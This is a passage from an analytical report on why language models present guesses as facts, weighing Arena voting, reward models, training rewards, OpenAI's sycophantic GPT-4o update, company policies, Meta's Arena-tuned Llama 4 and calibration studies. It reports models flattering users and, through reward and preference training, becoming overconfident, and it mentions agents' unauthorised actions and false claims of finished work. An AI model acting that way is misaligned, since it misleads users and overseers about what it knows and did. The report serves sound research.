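Fein and colleagues then removed much of this bias without retraining. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, *h*, before it gives a score. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain answers, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction, *p*, that stands for hedging. Subtracting that component leaves

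*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

where *p* has length 1. After this change, the reward models usually scored a direct answer higher on questions they could judge correctly and a hedged answer higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so a good reward model does not need the bias. The makers of the newer models had already worked to remove an older bias towards long answers, and some had gone so far that their models now penalised length. They had left the bias against hedging in place.

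Some developers use a language model as the judge in place of a reward model or human raters. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena comparisons as human voters. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama did, compared with 8% among human voters. AI judges declare far fewer ties, which raises every win rate, so the ratio of wins to losses is a better measure. That ratio was 0.16 among human voters, 0.62 with GPT-4o and 0.46 with Llama.

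The AI judges were no more favourable than human voters to replies in which a model declined because it lacked the ability or information to answer. After adjustments, these replies did 20 percentage points worse with both human voters and GPT-4o, and 29 points worse with Llama. Replacing voters with AI judges would therefore weaken the pressure against ethical refusals, but not the pressure against saying "I don't know".

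### From reward models to trained models

Even a slight preference among voters can have a large effect after training. Suppose people choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged one 55% of the time. A reward model that matches these choices gives the plain version an advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. When developers train a language model on this reward, they usually penalise it for drifting from its starting point, and a number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of a plain answer by e^(0.20/*β*). If *β* is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, and a model that used to hedge half of its answers would end up hedging about 12% of them. Real training is more complicated, because the reward also depends on everything else in the reply.

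The best evidence that something like this happened comes from older models. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 from successive training stages, using prompts that asked for an expression of certainty or doubt. The pretrained version and the one trained on written examples produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty. The version trained on human preferences did the reverse, and so did the chat versions of Llama 2 compared with their pretrained versions.

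The prompts probably explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that raters did not favour added certainty. Prompting the model to state how sure it was discouraged the plain statements that raters liked best. That left expressions of certainty and doubt, and the OpenAssistant reward model scored certainty much higher. The comparison is limited because released versions of a model can differ in more than one stage of training.

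Hosking and colleagues found what they called preliminary evidence of the same effect. Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta customised to win votes on Arena provides more direct evidence. Findeis and colleagues compared its replies with the public version's replies to the same prompts. The obvious differences were that the Arena version's replies were longer in nearly every pair (a strength score of 0.97), used more bold and italic type (0.96) and were more enthusiastic (0.95). The Arena version admitted uncertainty only slightly less often (−0.03), and confidence was not among the five traits that had increased most. However, a trait that matters for few prompts always scores near zero on this measure, so the score could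 hide a real change in hedging.

None of these studies traces a preference for direct answers from Arena's votes through a reward model to a current language model. Fein and colleagues did not examine how far language models pick up the biases during training, and they note that other parts of the process may matter too. The last step of the voting view therefore rests mainly on studies of models from 2023 or earlier and on how training generally works.

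### Whether voters are wrong to prefer a direct answer

A voter who cannot check two conflicting answers has a good reason to pick the one that sounds surer. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. Suppose a voter sees one of each, from two models whose errors are unrelated. The chance that only the sure answer is right is 0.53 × 0.68, or 36%, more than double the chance that only the doubtful one is right, which is 0.32 × 0.47, or 15%. Voters also lose nothing by disliking a hedge that a model attaches to every reply, since they can't use it to work out which replies to doubt.

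But the same figures mean that nearly half of the confident answers were wrong. A vote records only which of two answers the person preferred, and the better one may still be untrustworthy. Hosking and colleagues' raters were also plainly mistaken in finding more errors in the cautious answers, which had fewer. People who cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones will reward directness in both, whereas in Fein and colleagues' ordering it makes a correct answer better and a wrong answer worse.

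Choosing the answer that sounds surer can work for one voter but fail once developers train models on millions of votes. A sure tone is informative only as long as models hedge when they are unsure. If training removes the hedges from wrong answers too, tone no longer helps anyone choose between answers.

People can learn to use a model's hedges well if they find out whether its answers were right. Zhou and colleagues had other participants play 50 rounds of the capitals game and told them the result after each one. When the model expressed certainty only about correct answers and doubt only about wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident errors in the first 20 rounds, and made the right decision in only 86% of the rounds where the model's tone was reliable. A third group saw five correct answers that the model had doubted, but recovered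 fully, reaching 98% in the later rounds. Arena's voters get no such feedback, since they aren't told which answer was true.

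## The view that other causes matter more than leaderboards

A company that ignored every leaderboard could still produce a model that presents guesses as facts. It would probably use the same architecture as its rivals, train on problems with checkable answers, collect ratings from its own customers and decide for itself how sure the model should sound. A sceptic can argue that any of these is the real cause.

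### Architecture

*Incentives or Ontology?*, by Richard Ackermann and Simeon Emanuilov, is a direct rebuttal of Kalai and colleagues. It concerns the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, which takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The argument is that a transformer has no inner signal of ignorance, so no incentive can teach it when to abstain:

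1. A transformer always computes a next token. It has no separate way of staying silent, so it never chooses guessing over abstaining.
2. Its probabilities come from patterns in text. A low probability means that the wording is unusual, not that the model lacks a fact.
3. A rare fact and a missing fact therefore look the same from inside the model. Both give a weak signal, and the model fills the gap with whatever fits the pattern.
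4. "I don't know" is just another string of tokens. The model produces it in contexts like those where the phrase appeared in training.
5. A reward for abstaining can make the phrase more common, but it cannot make it appear on the right questions.

The first and fourth steps are true but settle little, because a model that prints "I don't know" has in practice abstained. The argument depends on whether anything computed inside the model separates the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. A number that tends to be lower before a wrong answer would be enough, even if it didn't count as knowledge in a philosopher's sense.

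The rebuttal's evidence comes from an external checker that Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) built for questions about American rivers and described in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*. They stored 118,047 facts as triples, each linking a river to something else by a relation such as "has tributary". When a language model drafts an answer, the checker turns the claim into a triple and looks for support among the stored facts. It also applies rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If the claim fails, the system abstains.

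With the checker, the system got 89.1% of the questions right and gave no false answers when the stored facts did not support an answer. The researchers also tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to abstain by itself. They replaced incorrect answers in its training data with "I don't know", but only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate.

The checker's perfect record follows largely from the definitions, because it abstains when the stored facts do not support a claim, and Ackermann and Emanuilov count those abstentions as appropriate. A language model had also filled in about 15% of the data, so a supported claim could still be false. The experiment with Gemma is a weak test of incentives, since it used one small model, one run and written examples instead of a reward. An outside checker can clearly prevent errors where someone has written down the relevant facts, but this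 does not show that a model cannot learn to do part of the checking itself.

There is good evidence that models do have a usable confidence signal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that a model's confidence predicted whether it would abstain, and that raising or lowering the signal inside a model changed how often it abstained. Confidence was also a much better predictor than the difficulty or wording of the question. This weakens a reply that a defender of the architectural argument could make, that models merely learn which kinds of question call for "I don't know".

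Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that errors are unavoidable. They imagine a list of all possible models and a list of all possible questions. They define the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. A second proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for all programs, so every model must get infinitely many cases wrong.

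The proofs rule out a model that answers every question correctly, but they don't show that a model has to present a guess as fact instead of answering "I don't know". The argument from the two lists counts any output other than the true answer as a failure, including "I don't know", and the proof about the halting problem allows only yes or no as outputs. Mohsin and colleagues themselves list binary grading among the sources of hallucination.

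A weaker version of the architectural argument still holds. If a model is confident and wrong, its confidence gives it no reason to abstain, whatever the penalty for an error. Incentives can lead a model to use its signal of uncertainty, but cannot add information that the signal lacks.

### Training rewards

When a program can check an answer, a binary reward is the obvious way to train a model. This reward stopped Wei and colleagues' small model from ever abstaining, but it can also improve accuracy. On this view, guessing is a side effect of an easy and effective way to teach models mathematics and programming, and would happen even without public rankings.

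The trouble comes from which replies earn the point, not from the reward being all-or-nothing. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on requests from real chatbot users. For each request they collected up to ten web pages, and a larger model compared the reply with the most relevant passages. A reply scored 0 if it contradicted those passages at any point and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scored as high as a correct answer.

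A model could get full marks under this rule by never answering. To prevent that, Chen and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and this penalty kept correct answers likely. Wrong answers to short factual questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and the model was about as accurate as before when told to make its best guess. In long answers, the share of false claims fell by 39%, while the number of correct claims hardly changed.

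These results also count against the architectural argument. If the model had abstained at random, cutting its wrong answers by that much would also have removed about 54% of its correct ones. It kept most of them, so the training must have used something that distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

It is harder to say whether training rewards are a separate cause or the way leaderboards affect models, because the experiments changed only the reward, not the public rankings. An outsider cannot run the reverse test, which would keep a company's reward fixed and change the leaderboard. Even a finding of no effect would not rule out the leaderboard's influence if the company had originally chosen its reward to get a better score.

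The two causes can overlap even in research on honesty. Chen and colleagues tracked ten measures of general ability, including several well-known benchmarks, and stopped training if the model's score on any of them dropped by more than 10%. This was a sensible way to avoid ruining a useful model, but it meant that benchmark scores influenced which version of a more honest model they kept. A company could apply the same rule with a tighter limit without thinking of itself as chasing a leaderboard.

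Training rewards are a more immediate cause than leaderboards, but they are a separate cause only to the extent that companies would have chosen the same rewards without the rankings. Many companies probably would have if they only wanted a model that solves more problems.

### Product signals

Companies also use their own products to learn what people like. The best-documented case began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release the next day and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took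 about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It followed with a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each affects the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

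A change of weights can lead a model to flatter people even if nobody decided that it should. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal 10%, the candid reply leads by 0.7 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings and habits were compared with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, which it later said was "the wrong call".

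Neither account mentions a public leaderboard. OpenAI's own users supplied the votes, and the company used them to train the model and to decide on its release. These votes may also be a much larger source of pressure than Arena. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If 2% of them rated one answer a week, OpenAI would collect 10 million ratings a week, more than Arena's text leaderboard had counted in total by November 2026.

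Still, the episode is only indirect evidence about confidence. A sycophantic model agrees with the user, which can mean sounding sure or backing down, and OpenAI did not report whether the update hedged or abstained less. OpenAI had also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The episode also gives some support to the voting view, because people rewarded answers they liked and the model produced more such answers. It counts only against the claim that leaderboards are the main source of those rewards.

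The episode also shows that a company can quickly correct an obvious fault. The flattery embarrassed OpenAI publicly within days, whereas a wrong date stated confidently may go unnoticed. Before the episode, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases. Afterwards, it promised to let such problems stop a launch even when users liked the model.

### Deliberate choice

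Companies also write down how they want their models to handle uncertainty. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the company tells the model to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence and to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. It also warns against "excessive qualifications" on questions where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view.

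The strength of a default matters as well. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule, but the context of a conversation can be enough to override a guideline. Under the 2025 version, a model could drop its hedges because a user seemed to want brisk answers, but it could not start lying for the same reason.

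Anthropic puts the matter more strongly. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it asks its model Claude to admit uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". It treats this as part of honesty, which it wants Claude to treat as almost an absolute rule. It calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are given to avoid controversy or placate people. Both companies therefore want a model's confidence to match its knowledge, without hedging for its own sake.

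OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether a model may pretend not to know something. OpenAI allows this in rare cases where a straight answer, or even an open refusal, would reveal protected information. In one example, a user asks whether certain chemicals, which combine into a weapon, have any known uses when mixed in a given order. The approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any. A tester would record this refusal as an abstention. Anthropic lets Claude withhold dangerous information but says it should basically never lie, so Claude would have to decline openly.

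Written rules do not guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. It admits that training can accidentally produce behaviour that conflicts with the rules, and that some behaviours, including expressing calibrated uncertainty, may need their own training methods. A company may therefore sincerely ask for humility in its rules and still reward overconfidence in training.

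The sceptic's best evidence for deliberate choice is that companies facing the same leaderboards release very different models. When Kumaran and colleagues added the option to abstain to a set of factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o took it 56.6% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B only 4%. Company policy may not explain the whole gap, since how often a model abstains can also change a lot with the wording of the prompt. But GPT-4o should not have abstained so often if accuracy scores forced every developer to build models that guess, so a company can evidently resist that pressure.

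A defender of the leaderboard explanation can accept all this, because selection can push every company in the same direction without making their models alike. Suppose that, without leaderboards, one company's models would abstain on 60% of the questions they could not answer and another's on 10%. If competition halved these rates to 30% and 5%, the first company's models would still abstain six times as often as the second's, even though leaderboards had a large effect on both. Detecting such a shift requires comparing models over time, or before and after a leaderboard changes its scoring, because a comparison of companies at one moment cannot reveal it.

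### Rival predictions

The reply protects the leaderboard explanation by making it compatible with any set of abstention rates, so the explanation can't be used to predict them. The other causes lead to more specific predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the leaderboard explanation does not |
|---|---|
| Architecture | No reward or scoring rule can teach a model to abstain on the right questions. Only an outside check can make abstention reliable. |
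| Training rewards | A model trained with a binary reward guesses more even if nobody ever ranks it. Changing the reward changes the model while the leaderboards stay the same. |
| Product signals | A model's tone shifts when its developer changes how it uses customers' ratings, even if the developer ignores public votes. Models trained without such ratings do not shift. |
| Deliberate choice | Each company's models keep their own level of abstention across generations and change when the company changes its policy, whatever happens to the rankings. |

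Outsiders can test some of these predictions more easily than others. Companies seldom announce changes to a reward, and OpenAI explained its use of thumbs-up data only after the update had gone wrong. Changes to written policies and to a leaderboard's scoring rules are public and dated. If a prominent leaderboard began to penalise errors and several companies' models then abstained more, without a matching change in their policies, deliberate choice would be a poor explanation. If only one company's models changed, soon after it had rewritten its policy, the leaderboard would be the less likely cause.

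## Whether leaderboard results change what companies train and release

The guessing view and the voting view both depend on companies acting on leaderboard results. The best evidence that they do is a company saying it tuned a model for a ranking. Records of a company testing many versions and publishing one are weaker evidence, because they don't show why it picked that one. Scores quoted at a launch are weaker still, since a company can quote a flattering score without having worked towards it.

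### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta has come closest to an admission. In early April 2025, it released two models for anyone to download, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch post advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Maverick, which put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta described the experimental version elsewhere in its materials as "optimized for conversationality".

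Users noticed that Llama 4 behaved differently on Arena before they knew why. Interconnects' newsletter post *Llama 4* reported that many people had found its behaviour there drastically different from its behaviour elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended instructions. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described that version's replies as long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

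The experimental version of Maverick fell from second place to fifth when Arena's correction for length and formatting was applied. LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and by 12 April it stood 32nd. The Decoder cautioned that many models in the ranking were separated by only a few points. When Arena later began to correct for emoji and sentiment as well, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Grok-3's drop suggests that its style also won votes, but it doesn't suggest that xAI designed the style to do so.

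Meta had not clearly broken any of LMArena's rules, but LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to tighten the rules. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on test questions. He blamed early technical problems with running the models for the uneven quality people were seeing.

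Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a blunter account as he left the company. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the Financial Times, in an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. His account fits what Meta had already conceded, but he was not a close witness. He had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he had also fallen out with the company over its direction.

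Meta produced a version of its model that suited Arena's voters, then used the result to promote a model that behaved differently. This is good evidence that a leaderboard can affect what a company builds, but much weaker evidence that the leaderboard changed the models people use, because Meta did not release the version it had tested on Arena.

### Many private versions and one published score

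Even without designing a model to win votes, a company can enter several versions and keep the one voters prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how often this happens, combining records of about two million Arena votes that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. The team began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

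The researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from Arena between January and March 2025 to find models that companies were testing in secret. They identified 27 private versions from Meta, all in the month before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Counting Arena's separate image leaderboard would add 16 for Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. They suspect the practice is older, because the top place sometimes changed hands quickly. Google took it on 14 November 2024, OpenAI on 20 November, and Google again on 21 November with another version of Gemini.

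In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected to the charge of favouritism but did not dispute the count of Meta's private tests. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Elsewhere LMArena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models and wrote that each vote had "shaped real-world AI performance and development". The two sides therefore agree that private testing is common, but disagree about whether access was fair and how much the testing inflates scores.

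### How choosing the best version also chooses a style

Suppose a company has four versions of a model that know the same things. Two hedge when unsure and two answer firmly. Voters choose the firm style about 51% of the time, which gives it a 10-point rating advantage. With only about 1,200 votes per version, luck typically moves each measured rating 10 points up or down.

| Version | Style | True rating | Luck | Measured rating |
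|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hedges when unsure | 1,200 | +8 | 1,208 |
| B | Hedges when unsure | 1,200 | −6 | 1,194 |
| C | Answers firmly | 1,210 | +9 | 1,219 |
| D | Answers firmly | 1,210 | −7 | 1,203 |

The company releases version C and advertises a score of 1,219. Nine of those points are luck and will disappear as new votes come in, but the firm style will remain because it is part of the model. This can happen even if nobody at the company wanted a firmer model or noticed that C was one.

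Testing more versions makes this selection more reliable. With one version of each style, the firm one scores higher 76% of the time. With five of each, a firm one scores highest about 86% of the time, even though voters' preference is no stronger.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from publishing only the best of many versions. Their paper gives inconsistent estimates of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from twenty, although testing more versions should increase the gain. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and that the size of the gain depended entirely on that choice. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

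LMArena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone. If 50 equally good versions each received 3,000 votes, the luckiest would score roughly 14 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require either very few votes or versions that differ in how much voters really like them.

LMArena welcomes gains that come from real differences, and wrote that Arena helps companies identify their best models, "and that is a good thing". This is a reasonable defence of the ranking's accuracy, but it also supports the voting view. If fresh votes cancel out luck, the version that stays on top is the one voters prefer, whatever their reasons. Those reasons will include correct answers and working code, and may include tone.

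Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies, about 20 points either way, overlapped. The margins for the larger pair also overlapped, though only just, so the experiment is weak evidence of any real difference between the versions. Even so, a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two scores can gain several places by luck until more votes arrive.

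Outsiders have a harder time establishing whether companies choose models by such scores. According to industry testimony from Singh and colleagues, a developer usually finishes with several candidates that do well on different tests and about equally well overall. The final choice is a compromise, and a clear lead on a leaderboard like Arena can tip it. They do not describe a particular model that a company chose this way.

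### Training on Arena's prompts

Besides using Arena to choose between versions of a model, a company can record the prompts its models receive there and learn from them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

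LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also said that open models' share of the data was 40.9%, not the 8.8% given in the paper. Much of this dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues use "open source" only for fully open models, whose share they put at 8.9%. Adding the other models with downloadable weights brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

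Old prompts are useful for training because people keep asking the same things. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging each reply against one from Llama 3.1 8B. To check general knowledge, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

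| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms, and MMLU accuracy fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not certain to apply to Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from models built for many purposes, and it might not hold for a model trained on the kind of prompt that the test contains.

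The experiment shows that a company could gain a good deal from Arena's data without making its model more knowledgeable. The copies may have learned to handle the kinds of puzzles and coding requests that Arena's visitors like to send, or to answer in a manner that pleases the judge. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the copies hedged less, so the result does not show that Arena's data makes a model sound more confident.

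### Scores quoted at launch

Fixed-answer tests have no equivalent of the Maverick case, so the evidence about them comes mostly from the numbers that companies choose to publish, which vary in kind. Meta advertised votes. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's 2025 launch post for Gemini 3 as an example of a company using accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, which the test's makers had not intended. As an example of net scoring, they cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a long technical report that probably has far fewer readers than a launch post. They also use OpenAI's system cards for o4-mini and GPT-5 to show how often its models gave wrong answers, so OpenAI too was publishing more than accuracy.

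The choice of metric can change which model looks best. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on one model from each of four companies, without saying how they would score the answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 43 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 7 |

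They used each model's default settings and warn that this was not a controlled comparison. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 comes last on accuracy but second on net score, because it left about a third of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro leads on both measures, so Google did not need to choose accuracy over net score to make its model look better than the others.

It is hard to infer from launch documents how scores affect training, because a company may choose which scores to publish based on how its model already behaves. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to publish net scores for a model that often abstains, whatever its reasons for training the model that way. A company whose model rarely abstains would have a commercial reason not to. The guessing view, by contrast, requires that scores influence how models behave. The documents show that companies want to be seen doing well on accuracy,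 which gives development teams some reason to protect it, but also that companies are willing to publish other measures.

### Arena's rules since 2025

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The rule that Arena announced on 18 September 2025 covers more models. It puts a "preliminary" tag on any model that a company tested anonymously and then released, until enough new votes arrive.

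The tag deals with luck but not with style, because new voters will have much the same tastes as the earlier ones. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena for two stronger measures: publishing the score of every version a company enters, with no option to withdraw it, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's changelog mentions neither measure up to October 2026. It does show that Amazon did some of its testing in the open, as five dated versions of an experimental chat model joined the text leaderboard between October 2025 and March 2026.

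Arena now also ranks models on something other than appeal. Its Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims of having finished work. A company that used this index to choose between model versions would be selecting for a kind of honesty, but not for hedging or abstention on factual questions.

### The missing case

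Nobody has yet documented a company changing how confident a model is because of its leaderboard ranking. Meta tuned a model for conversation and entered it on Arena, but Findeis and colleagues found little sign that it hedged less. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering followed ratings from the company's own users, not a public ranking.

The absence of a known case is not strong evidence that it has never happened. Outsiders see only the version that a company publishes, and a preference worth ten rating points could decide which version that is without anyone at the company discussing tone. Arena holds the records that would settle the question, since it has the votes on the versions that companies tested and then discarded. If it released samples of those versions' replies, as it did for Maverick, researchers could count the hedges in them and compare the counts with those for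 the version that the company kept. Meta's 27 versions would be enough to start.

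## Whether newer models are better or worse calibrated

If competition for leaderboard places made models overconfident, newer models should be no better calibrated than older ones. Researchers can check this by following a single model through its later training or by comparing successive released models, and people often confuse the two. Later training often makes a model's calibration worse, but newer models have much lower calibration errors than the ones they replaced, largely because they get more questions right.

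### The same model before and after later training

OpenAI published the best-known early example in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and treated the probability the model gave each option as its confidence. The pretrained model had a calibration error of 0.007, or less than one percentage point. After later training, which included training on human preferences, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. OpenAI compared only these two versions, so the result does not show which stage of training increased the error.

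Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied many more models, using questions without multiple-choice options. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the replies that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 replies said Paris, its confidence was 70%.

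The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with up to about 70 billion parameters, covering school mathematics, competition mathematics, trivia and SimpleQA. Nearly all the pretrained models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models trained further after pretraining were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B, to find out which training stage harmed calibration. The pretrained version and one trained further on written examples were better calibrated. The version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers was badly miscalibrated. This is only one family of models, but the result suggests that preference training harms calibration more than training on written examples does.

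The explanation lies in how each stage scores a model. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Take a model that is right 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Its average penalty for those answers is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the penalty would fall to about 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which would explain why models become calibrated without anyone aiming for it.

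A reward for good answers works differently. Suppose a model gives answer A in 60% of its replies and answer B in 40%, and these percentages match each answer's chance of being correct. The model will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gave answer A, it would be right 60% of the time, so the reward pushes it towards A. All 50 replies will then agree, and the model's measured confidence will be 100%, although its chance of being right is only 60%. It has become more useful but less well calibrated, without losing any knowledge. Preference training can have the same effect even if raters don't prefer a confident tone.

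Reasoning step by step before answering also worsened calibration. It made pretrained models underconfident on mathematics. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up a small share of the 50 replies. Post-trained models that reasoned this way were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on competition problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. A model usually can't do that when it has to work out the answer. To test this, they trained small add-ons to predict the answers that Qwen2.5 models would give to school problems. The models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated.

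Evidence on training for reasoning is also mixed. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues described earlier, training with a binary reward made stated confidence more reliable on the kind of question used in training but less reliable on unfamiliar tests.

### Successive models on Humanity's Last Exam

Every model tested on *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) has to state its confidence, so the results can be used to compare the calibration of released models. On 7 August 2025, Scale AI's HLE leaderboard gave calibration errors for 33 models, and 26 were above 70%. By late 2026, the Scale Labs version had eleven entries with accuracy above 30% and a published calibration error. Their median error was 47%, and the highest was 57%.

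The table lists models from four companies in rough order of release. The last column gives the calibration error of an imaginary model that has the same accuracy but states 90% confidence for every answer.

| Company | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always said 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 87 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 82 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 70 |
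| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 85 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 68 |
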